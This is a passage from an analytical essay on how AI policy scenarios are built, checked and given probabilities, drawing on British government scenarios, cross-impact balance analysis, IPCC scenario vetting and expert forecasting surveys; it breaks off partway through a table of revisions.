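Six uncertainties with two settings each give $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and with the five-point British scale there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$. Many of these are implausible, but the rest would still be more than any cabinet could discuss. Ministers may remember four or five scenarios, which is so few that whole regions of the space go unexamined.

The two collections can be different sizes. About six pathways would be few enough for officials to learn by name, and they should include the case missing from the British set, in which AI is very capable but adoption is slow. There can be dozens of event entries, because emergency planners look up only the relevant ones. Analysts could also store less prominent combinations as data without narratives, so that modellers can test a policy against hundreds of them and report where it fails. If the failures cluster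 around one combination, it should get its own narrative.

Local entries pose a similar problem, because a global scenario is too general for a hospital manager and a local one is hard to compare with those from elsewhere. The British health department compromised by keeping the structure of the national scenarios but redefining the uncertainties. "Access", for example, became the health system's ability to run AI at scale. The department then examined each scenario for its effects on patients, staff and fairness, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible.

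The department also assumed advanced AI and dropped the two of the five scenarios with slow progress. That saved effort, but the department cannot use the exercise to examine what happens to a hospital that cuts administrative staff expecting AI that then arrives late or works badly.

A library could let local authors add detail and replace local values, such as the number of public websites, as long as they list every shared assumption they change and every pathway they leave out. Global entries and their local versions should link to each other, because if health ministries in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia all make the same change to a global entry, that entry is probably wrong.

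## How are scenarios constructed?

Most scenario builders choose a few uncertain factors, combine their possible outcomes, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write stories about a handful of the rest. A computer can combine the outcomes, but people have to make the choices in the other steps, and those choices affect the result far more than the combining does.

### The British method

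The British scenarios of 2026 update an earlier set, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science for short) developed quickly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes four stages:

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties, such as market structure and public sentiment, and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
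2. For each of the five, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, either large technology companies own most of the leading models and control who uses them, or many start-ups and open-source developers have their own.
3. Two outcomes for each of five factors give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick the five most diverse and interesting.
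4. The team wrote a narrative for each of the five and replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

GO-Science concedes that two outcomes per factor are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it needed to simplify to reach a manageable number of combinations. The consistency check then removed 19 combinations, and the vote removed another eight that had passed the check. This narrowing is harder to defend than the simplification because the chapter on method gives the counts but not the rejected combinations or the reasons. Readers who notice that a particular future is missing therefore can't tell whether the experts found it incoherent or just less interesting.

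Half of the 32 combinations had strong global cooperation, but none of the five final scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for cooperation. GO-Science had also deliberately ruled out largely favourable scenarios, because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need new policies. Augmented Growth, which scores 5 for cooperation, was presumably no less plausible in 2023, but GO-Science added it only in 2026, to give a more balanced picture.

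Someone also had to choose the five scenarios in the 2026 set, because even if a consistency check had removed 99% of its 15,625 combinations, about 156 would have remained. Although the Government Office for Science says it used the same methodology as before, its account of the update mentions desk research, expert workshops and peer review but no new shortlist or vote.

### Ruling out pairs

GO-Science based its consistency check on general morphological analysis, a method that the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed for problems that are hard to quantify. Analysts list the factors and the possible states of each, then judge whether each pair of states can hold at once. They discard every combination of states that contains an incompatible pair.

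Working with pairs takes far less effort, because $n$ factors of $s$ states each give $s^n$ combinations but only $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}s^2$ pairs. The last row of the table is an example from *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022).

| Set | Factors | States of each | Combinations | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, 2023 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
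| British, 2026 | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |
| Ritchey's example | 7 | 6 | 279,936 | 756 |

According to Ritchey, the check typically removes 90% or even 99% of combinations. He gives three reasons for forbidding a pair: the two states contradict each other by definition, experience suggests they are very unlikely to occur together, or the analysts do not want to consider them. He advises using the last reason carefully and always labelling it.

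The Centre for Future Generations published some of its reasoning, so readers can dispute it. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It then ruled out some combinations, such as an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it judged that governments would not treat AI as such a high security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. That judgement, which a defence ministry might well dispute, eliminated 128 of the 512 combinations, since excluding one pair of values for two yes-or-no parameters removes a quarter of the total.

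The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It wanted to keep the number of scenarios down and thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. That is reasonable for a short report, but a government deciding whether to permit open models would want the missing case for comparison.

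Comparing every pair also exposes vague definitions, a process Ritchey calls "garbage detection". For example, the Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in its list of parameters, but as at least a year in its explanation of a forbidden combination.

Checking pairs doesn't catch every contradiction, however. Suppose a country trains a leading AI model at home, imports no chips and has no chip industry. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can be true only if the country has a stockpile of chips. For this reason, the Centre checked some groups of three. Morphological analysis also can't represent causes. Analysts can record that fast AI progress and high adoption are compatible, but not that one makes the other more likely.

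### Scoring influences

Cross-impact balance analysis adds the causes. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the rule for finding consistent combinations. Let $z$ be a combination in which factor $i$ has the state $z_i$, and let $C_{ij}(z_i, l)$ be the score for the influence of that state on state $l$ of factor $j$. The total score of state $l$ is

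$$\theta_j(l) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, l),$$

and the combination is consistent if

$$\theta_j(z_j) \geq \theta_j(l) \quad \text{for every factor } j \text{ and every state } l.$$

For every factor, the state in the scenario must have a total score at least as high as that of any alternative state.

The table gives an invented example with three factors: AI capability (fast or slow progress), adoption (high or low) and international cooperation (high or low). Each row shows how one state influences the others.

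| Influence of | Fast | Slow | High adoption | Low adoption | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | – | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Slow | – | – | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| High adoption | +1 | −1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Low adoption | −1 | +1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| High cooperation | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Low cooperation | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The combination of fast progress, high adoption and high cooperation fails because high cooperation scores −1 while low cooperation scores +1. Capability and adoption both pass. High adoption adds 1 to "fast" and high cooperation subtracts 1, so "fast" scores 0. "Slow" also scores 0, and a tie counts as a pass. High adoption scores +2, compared with −2 for low adoption.

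The next table shows the total score of each factor's chosen state in all eight combinations. Opposite states have opposite scores here, so a state passes if its score is zero or more.

| Capability, adoption, cooperation | Capability score | Adoption score | Cooperation score | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, low | +2 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, high, high | 0 | +2 | −1 | No |
| Fast, low, low | 0 | −2 | +1 | No |
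| Fast, low, high | −2 | −2 | −1 | No |
| Slow, high, high | 0 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Slow, high, low | −2 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Slow, low, high | +2 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow, low, low | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |

Only two combinations remain. In both, adoption is high exactly when cooperation is low, although neither factor directly influences the other. The method's main strength is finding such indirect effects, which few people would notice by reading a list of assumptions. Weimer-Jehle demonstrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. Only two of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent, and the opinions of two people who don't directly influence each other turn out to be linked.

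The example also shows how much power the people who fill in the matrix have over the scenarios. These scores exclude any future in which AI progresses fast and countries cooperate. If the experts thought that fast progress had no effect on cooperation, they would enter zeros, and fast progress with high adoption and high cooperation would become consistent. If they thought that fast progress would frighten governments into working together, they would reverse the signs, and cooperation would be high in both surviving scenarios. A diplomat who received only the finished scenarios would not know that the prospects for a treaty depended on one pair of numbers.

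The choice of factors matters just as much. The example, like the British set, has no future with fast progress and low adoption. Adding a fourth factor, legal barriers, can make such a future consistent. If strong barriers favour low adoption by 3 and hinder high adoption by 3, and nothing else influences or depends on the barriers, then fast progress, low adoption, low cooperation and strong barriers form a consistent combination. A finance ministry using only the first three factors would have concluded that this future made no sense.

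A combination that fails the consistency test can still occur, but the other factors would tend to push it towards something else. The method doesn't estimate how long that would take. For example, fast progress with cooperation might last five years before rivalry ended it. Those five years could be the whole period of interest for AI scenarios that stop in 2030, so builders should be slower to discard inconsistent combinations than they would be for a scenario that runs to 2100.

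Scoring also takes a lot of work. Influence has a direction, so each pair of states needs two scores. The six British uncertainties, with five states each, would need 750 scores, twice the number of pairs in a morphological analysis. In *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, Broll and Blumberg limited the work by reducing many possible driving factors to a few external ones, and arrived at four energy scenarios up to 2050. In a later textbook, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) lists the time required and the limited number of factors among the method's drawbacks. He also warns that the method examines people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

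### Asking experts well

If the result depends on the experts' scores, how organisers collect them deserves as much care as the formula. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts separately answer the same precisely worded questions and give their reasons. The organisers circulate an anonymous summary, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, when the answers stop changing, the organisers report the median and the spread.

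Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others. Written reasons let someone with unusual knowledge change the group's mind, and the spread of answers shows how much disagreement remains. Organisers of structured elicitation often add test questions whose answers they know, to see which experts are overconfident. They also often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. If the vote on the British shortlist was an ordinary vote, it lacked most of these features. Voters in an ordinary vote don't have to explain their choices, and a scenario with only a few well-informed supporters can easily lose.

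Delphi cannot correct an error that all the experts share, and agreement after several rounds may only mean that people got tired of defending a minority view. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) lists further weaknesses of expert panels in general: panels are small and hand-picked, dominant members can decide the outcome, and records rarely include dissent.

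Averaging makes the loss of dissent worse in a cross-impact matrix. Suppose nine experts judge how fast progress affects low cooperation, and five answer +2 while four answer −2. The average is about +0.2. In the example above, nothing else influences cooperation when progress is fast, so even this small positive number rules out any scenario that combines fast progress with cooperation, just as if all nine experts had agreed. It is better to calculate the scenarios separately for the two camps and publish both results. Weimer-Jehle lists separate evaluation by group as one of several ways to handle dissent.

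### Adding numbers

A scenario that experts describe in words can imply implausible numbers without anyone noticing. In the British scenario Transformation Economy, half of the workers displaced by AI find new jobs. If this displacement raised unemployment from 5% to 8% (invented figures) and the other half kept looking for work, firms must have displaced 6% of the workforce. Anyone can then ask whether 6% is too low in a world where AI can do most remote work. Economists can use models to check wages, prices and investment together in the same way. The Government Office for Science says that more modelling of AI's effects on productivity and growth is under way.

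Numbers for computing power need checking too. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the internal values it learns) multiplied by the amount of training data. The OECD reports that, in the leading models since 2010, parameters have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year and data by 2.6. Together these imply about 6.2-fold annual growth in computing power, but the OECD's figure is only "more than quadrupled". The estimates probably cover different sets of models, and a scenario that used all three trends would be inconsistent.

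Models are least reliable for the most unusual AI scenarios. Economists estimate their equations using data from a past in which people did nearly all cognitive work, so the equations may be of little use for a scenario like Take-Off. The OECD points out that the link between more computing power and better performance is an observed trend that may not continue. A model can show how large a training run a given budget buys, but someone still has to assume what the resulting system can do.

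Converting words into numbers can also create events that nobody intended. In the German energy scenario that Ross and Ross describe, climate policy stays at "medium" until 2040 and then moves to "high". Each label corresponds to one number, so the carbon price stays flat for 15 years and then jumps. Ross and Ross say this pattern comes from the method and is not a claim about real prices.

### Searching for where a policy fails

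A government with a good simulation model can reverse the usual order by starting from its policy and working back to scenarios. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out this approach, called scenario discovery, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and mark the runs in which the policy misses its goal. They then use an algorithm to search for a simple description of those runs, such as "adoption above 60% and a doubling time under four months", and build a scenario around it.

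Analysts judge it by two ratios:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures that fit the description}}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures that fit the description}}{\text{all runs that fit the description}}.$$

Suppose a retraining subsidy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The description fits 180 runs, and the subsidy fails in 150 of them. Coverage is therefore 75% (150 of 200) and density is 83% (150 of 180). A broader description would include more of the failures but also more runs in which the subsidy works, and a narrower one would include fewer of both. Analysts also want the description to have as few conditions as possible, since officials have to remember them.

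Scenario discovery avoids the vote. A combination gets a story because the policy fails there, even if no expert found it interesting. But the algorithm can find only failures that the model can produce, and governments would trust few models of AI's effects for this. Someone must also define failure, and a labour ministry and a finance ministry may define it differently for the same subsidy. Because scenario discovery gives each policy its own scenarios, it is better for testing a policy against a library's stored combinations than for choosing the few pathways that everyone shares.

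### Using AI to build scenarios

Researchers have started to automate much of this work. Ross and Ross had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on German energy policy. The simulated experts argued about each question and then had to agree. They settled on 15 factors with three states each, which allows more than 14 million combinations, and filled in the cross-impact matrix. A program then simulated 10,000 pathways to 2050. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can use them to look up the reasoning behind a particular score, which is rarely possible with a human panel.

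Ross and Ross estimate that the procedure takes days instead of months and suggest that it could help regions that cannot afford large panels. However, their proof of concept shows only that the procedure runs, not that its scores are good. The five experts are also characters played by one model, so they are not independent. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert, which would help somewhat.

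Their robustness check has a similar limit. The program adds random errors to the scores, with a typical size of 0.3, and measures how often a scenario stays consistent. In the three-factor example above, the two cooperation scores are 2 points apart, so errors of that size would almost never make fast progress compatible with cooperation. The exclusion would look robust even if the experts had the sign wrong. Ross and Ross also vary each score according to the panel's confidence in it, which is more useful if the panel members know which of their scores are guesses.

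Language models can also write scenarios and grade them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of risks from AI agents at work, used an OpenAI model to write scenarios and asked 45 workers in ten occupations to rate 450 of them. Since people could not review them all, a Google model also rated scenarios, and a second model re-rated 370. The two models rarely gave the same score out of five, but when the study grouped the scores into positive, neutral and negative, they agreed on plausibility 98.9% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two models that rate nearly every scenario as plausible will nearly always agree.

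Other researchers avoid language models because the stories these models write often contradict themselves. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) also object that morphological and cross-impact methods produce end states without the events that lead to them. Their program builds chains of events from explicit rules. For example, one country can start a war with another only after earlier coercion between them. The program then finds every outcome reachable within a set number of events.

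The researchers tested the program on six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events. The program found eight outcomes, with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. Three of those five pairs had fought by January 2026, and none of the other ten had. The researchers already knew this history when they wrote the rules, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test.

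A second case, on shipping, was less successful. The program correctly included the diversion of cargo from the Panama Canal, but attributed it to a blockage instead of drought. An official who prepared for that scenario would have bought salvage equipment instead of saving water. The program also missed the European factory stoppages that followed attacks on Red Sea shipping, because reaching them took a chain of more than five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues could draw on established lists of diplomatic events and supply-chain risks, but a panel working on AI would first have to agree on rules such as what must happen before a government nationalises a developer.

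A panel could use language models with less effort by asking several models from different developers to fill in the matrix before its experts do. It could then spend its meetings on the scores where people and models disagree. It should not count agreement among the models as independent support, because developers train them on much of the same text.

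## Can scenarios be tested or given probabilities?

Nobody can know in 2026 whether a scenario for 2030 will come true, but reviewers can check whether its assumptions are consistent, whether it starts from current conditions, whether the full set of scenarios covers what experts disagree about, and whether it would change anyone's decision. Forecasters can give probabilities for a measurable event with a date, but a probability for an entire scenario is usually undefined or misleading.

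### Do the assumptions fit together?

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) used cross-impact balance analysis to re-examine the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000. It found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency. It also used the method to generate and rank a very large number of other combinations, and found that the IPCC's set had too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

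The second finding is more useful to an AI panel, because reviewers reading only the published storylines could easily have missed the gap. The check came 12 years after publication, but a panel could run it on a draft. It would still test the scenarios only against the scorers' beliefs.

### Does the scenario start from the real world?

The IPCC has run the largest test of this kind, for the volume of its Sixth Assessment Report on cutting emissions (2022). Modelling teams had 22 months to submit scenarios to a database at IIASA. The scenarios had to come from a formal quantitative model and a published study. The teams submitted 3,131, of which 2,266 were global and had enough data for vetting. The vetters then compared each scenario's figures for about 2020 with observations:

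| Quantity | Observed | Allowed range | Failed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ from energy and industry | 37,646 Mt | ±20% | 55 | 49 |
| CO₂ including land use | 44,251 Mt | ±40% | 23 | 395 |
| Change in energy and industry CO₂, 2010–2020 | – | 0 to +50% | 74 | 450 |
| Methane | 379 Mt | ±20% | 139 | 476 |
| Carbon capture in the energy sector | – | 0 to 250 Mt | 77 | 565 |
| Primary energy | 578 EJ | ±20% | 73 | 380 |
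| Nuclear electricity | 9.77 EJ | ±30% | 266 | 397 |
| Solar and wind electricity | 8.51 EJ | ±50% | 377 | 430 |

(Mt is millions of tonnes a year, and EJ is exajoules, a unit of energy.)

To pass, a scenario had to meet every criterion for which it had data, and 1,686 (74%) did. Some that failed came from an earlier report and were out of date, including ones in which strict climate policy began in 2015. Researchers had designed others to deviate from history so that they could study how the models behave. The vetters also told each team its results, since a failure could simply mean that the team had counted nuclear energy differently.

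The rule in effect exempted 430 scenarios from the hardest criterion, the one for solar and wind power, because they included no figure for it. A panel vetting AI scenarios should therefore require each scenario to include a minimum set of numbers.

The IPCC also checked some values for 2030 and 2040, such as the amount of nuclear power, but only flagged the odd ones to its authors. That seems right, because vetters who threw out every strange-looking scenario would lose the ones planners most need to know about.

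Of the scenarios that passed, 1,202 ran to 2100 and included enough emissions data for the IPCC to classify them by warming. In 97 of these, warming stays below 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, and in 29 it exceeds 4°C. All of them agree with the recent past, so the test can remove scenarios that don't match recent data but is almost no help in choosing among the rest.

Vetting AI scenarios would require different tolerances. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of AI agents grows by 20% in about a month, so a scenario could pass at submission but fail by the time it is reviewed. It would be better to compare values for a fixed date and allow, for example, one doubling either way.

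### Why counting scenarios gives no odds

In a database of 1,202 scenarios, warming stays below 2°C with at least even odds in 700, or 58%. That share reflects what researchers chose to study after the Paris Agreement, not the chance that governments will keep warming that low. The IPCC states that the collection "is not a statistical sample" and that readers should not interpret its medians and ranges as likelihoods.

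The mix of models affects even the medians. *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* summarises an analysis by Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters of CICERO, the Norwegian climate institute that published it. Teams submitted results from more than 50 models, but two-thirds of the scenarios came from just four, and about half came from a single study. One model, REMIND, produced 42% of the 1.5°C scenarios. With all models included, the median cut in greenhouse gases by 2030 is 43%, the figure governments used in the plan they adopted at the 2022 climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh. The median rises to 50% without REMIND, whose scenarios cut emissions more slowly at first.

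An open AI library would have the same weakness. A developer with an interest in the result could submit hundreds of variants of one optimistic scenario. The library's editors could limit the damage by showing results model by model and never publishing a median for the whole collection.

### Schneider against Grübler and Nakicenovic

The IPCC gave no probabilities for its 2000 scenarios, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that if the experts did not say how likely each scenario was, users who knew less would supply their own probabilities. That same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C between 1990 and 2100. They stated this assumption, but a minister who looks at the middle of a chart makes a similar one without noticing.

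Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain world* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. They argued that a century of social and technological development happens only once and depends on choices people have not yet made.

The IPCC still cites their reply as a reason not to attach probabilities to scenarios. Yet in the same annex it writes that the likelihood of emissions as high as those in its most extreme pathway "has become small", because many countries now have climate policies. The British Government Office for Science also declines to give likelihoods for its AI scenarios, arguing that planners cannot resolve uncertainty, unlike risk, by collecting data or calculating probabilities. But its key findings include that AI "will likely" become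 more autonomous by 2030 and that a few companies will probably still dominate the frontier. An official who reads those findings will use them to rank the five scenarios by likelihood. This supports Schneider, since even authors who refuse to give probabilities imply them with words like "expected".

Grübler and Nakicenovic have the stronger argument when it comes to whole scenarios. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100% and would be hard to interpret. A government also can't sensibly assign a probability to passing a law while it is still deciding whether to pass it. For other questions, the case for probabilities is stronger with AI than with climate. One example is whether METR's time horizon will exceed 1,000 hours by a certain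 date. That question concerns the next few years, and there is a series of past measurements to draw on, so refusing to estimate the answer would ignore available information.

### What experts disagree about

A scenario set should cover the questions on which experts differ most. For AI, the best evidence of where they differ comes from the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited this survey in July 2026 for its estimate of American productivity.

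Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy overall and then again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

| Scenario | Software work AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
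|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better than every freelance engineer | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The scenarios also cover research, creative work and robots. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people.

The survey shows that the Panel's ambiguous figure of 1.2% a year is growth in total factor productivity from all causes, not AI's contribution. The rate in 2025 was already 0.97%, so the economists expected an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point. The Panel's 1.9 to 2.0% for rapid progress is also total growth.

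The Panel also reported that the vast majority of disagreement lies within scenarios and not between them. To see what this means, imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's range. The variance of the outcome $Y$ splits into two parts, where $S$ is the scenario:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid S]).$$

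The first part is the spread that remains once the scenario is known. The second comes from the differences between the scenarios' averages. Karger and colleagues divided each part again, into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement among them. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the shares are:

| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
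| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The Panel is right that nearly all the disagreement lies within scenarios (16.1 of 16.4 points). But disagreement is a small part of the total spread, most of which comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. The result is also not specific to labour markets, though the Panel suggests it is, and it does not apply to productivity, for which Karger and colleagues asked only for a single best guess.

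The analysis probably understates how much the pace of AI matters. Karger and colleagues had asked for ranges only overall and for the rapid scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. The table of scenarios allows a rough correction. With $p_s$ for each scenario's probability and $\mu_s$ for its median growth, the average is $\mu = 2.47\%$ and the variance between scenarios is

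$$\sum_s p_s(\mu_s - \mu)^2 = 0.19.$$

The total variance is $1.494^2 = 2.23$, so three separate scenarios would account for only about 8.5% of it. Merging the first two lowers the share to 5%, in line with the published figure.

Other limits are harder to correct for. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may be picturing different AI capabilities, and the analysis would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is limited, because respondents' written reasons show that they interpreted the scenarios fairly consistently. They also acknowledge that their sample may lack the people with the most extreme views on AI progress. They set out to test an earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025), which had concluded that the disagreement was mainly about AI.

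### A library sorted by speed of progress

These results weaken the case for a library whose scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves, like the OECD's set. If a finance ministry learned today that progress would not be rapid, the standard deviation of its growth forecast would fall only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points. If it learned that progress would be rapid, the standard deviation would rise to 1.98 points. The ministry mostly needs to know what happens after the technology exists, such as how long firms take to adopt it and whether displaced workers find new jobs.

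The library should therefore contain several futures with the same AI capabilities. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be 1.2% a year or lower, about half its recent rate, and a 10% chance that it would be 5.5% or higher. One pathway could describe a country where hospitals, courts and insurers take a decade to approve what AI can already do. Another could describe a country where firms reorganise around the same AI within two years. The British set lacks a scenario like the first, with capable AI and slow adoption, which these economists evidently consider plausible.

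The survey did not cover cyberattacks or loss of control. Speed of progress may still be the right way to sort those scenarios, because a single capable system in the wrong hands could do harm without wide adoption.

The survey also suggests a simple test of usefulness, which is whether the best estimate of a policy's effect changes from one scenario to another. Economists thought that retraining support would raise labour-force participation by half a percentage point by 2030, and by about twice as much if progress was rapid. In both scenarios, they estimated that a universal basic income would lower participation by two points and that more generous unemployment insurance would not change it. Comparing these scenarios would therefore help a labour ministry decide how much to spend on retraining. It would not help with a decision on a basic income, at least as far as participation is concerned,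 and the ministry would need scenarios that differ in some other way.

### Why vivid scenarios seem likely

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Readers often find a detailed scenario more probable, because the details make it easier to imagine.

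Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983) that professionals gave a higher probability to a detailed scenario than to a broader event that included it. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they divided 115 participants into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Each participant saw only one version, much like a minister who receives a single scenario.

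Splitting a future into several branches can similarly distort people's probability estimates. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists to give probabilities for possible futures for Canada, including its break-up over Quebec, before and after working through more detailed scenarios for each outcome. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. People who were open to many points of view were more prone to this than those who reasoned from one big idea. This is a difficulty for scenario planners, who generally try to make people more open-minded.

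Craig Fox and Tversky measured a similar effect in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty* (1998). They asked basketball fans how likely each team, division and conference was to win that year's American championship when eight teams remained. The fans' probabilities added up to about 1.02 for the two conferences, 1.44 for the four divisions and 2.40 for the eight teams. If officials rate the probability of eight AI scenarios one at a time, their totals may well exceed 1 too.

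Karger and colleagues guarded against both errors. They checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 1 and went back to people whose answers did not make sense. They also asked which scenario would be the best overall match, without requiring every detail to come true. This looser standard was necessary because their rapid scenario includes everything from factory robots to AI that negotiates its own book contracts, and the chance of all of it happening by 2030 is far below 14%.

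A library's editors could take similar precautions by printing a scenario's few essential assumptions above the story and asking experts to judge those before reading on. The editors should keep the story because officials need its details to rehearse a response. Some inflation of the scenario's perceived probability might offset the habit of ignoring unfamiliar futures, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out exactly.

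### Forecasts beside scenarios

A library could leave its scenarios without probabilities and publish forecasts of their indicators separately. Each forecasting question would need a measure, a threshold and a date, so that anyone could score the answers later. A common method is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. One event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the editors would need dozens of questions, many of them resolving within months.

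Conditional questions connect these forecasts to the scenarios. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration of AI progress would be, given various hypothetical results on tests of AI's ability to do AI research. A regulator could use such answers to decide in advance which test result should prompt action. Answers can also be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. The economists' three growth forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 2.47%, close to the 2.5% they gave when asked directly.

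A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, a problem shared by pandemic projections. The difference between two conditional forecasts may also have causes other than the condition. Karger and colleagues warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap between their scenarios is not purely the result of AI.

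Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys only a year apart. The forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasting skill in other fields does not guarantee accuracy about AI either. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

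AI systems are becoming an alternative source of forecasts. On the Institute's ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, better than the best language model's 0.101. The Institute's trend line projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Language models can answer thousands of questions every day at little cost, so a library could use them to keep many indicators up to date and save its human experts for questions with few precedents. Good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill on questions with few precedents, as the Olympiad forecast shows for people.

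Updating forecasts often would help more than searching for the perfect forecaster. Another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys computer scientists, economists and others every month. In February 2026 its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were similar. A library that published both sets of forecasts would let a finance ministry see that experts had changed their minds about AI but not about growth.

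Separate forecasts can still do harm if planners use them to discard scenarios. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability, about one chance in seven, and their field has repeatedly underestimated AI. A ministry that prepared only for the moderate scenario, because it had the highest probability, would be ignoring scenarios that these economists consider more than 50% likely in total.

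## When should a scenario be revised or retired?

A scenario needs revising when events make one of its assumptions outdated or when someone finds an error in it. Its editors should retire it when no revision would make it both plausible and useful. The British AI scenarios have already had one full revision, and parts of the new set were out of date within six months. Climate research has used scenarios for longer and has run into similar problems. People kept calling one pathway "business as usual" when it no longer was, and central banks built scenarios on a study that *Nature* later retracted.

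### What changed in the British set

The Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. The first set was therefore current for only 14 months after publication, and it was more than a year old when it came out. An annex to the new set lists the changes:

| 2026 scenario | Closest scenario in the first set | Changed scores |
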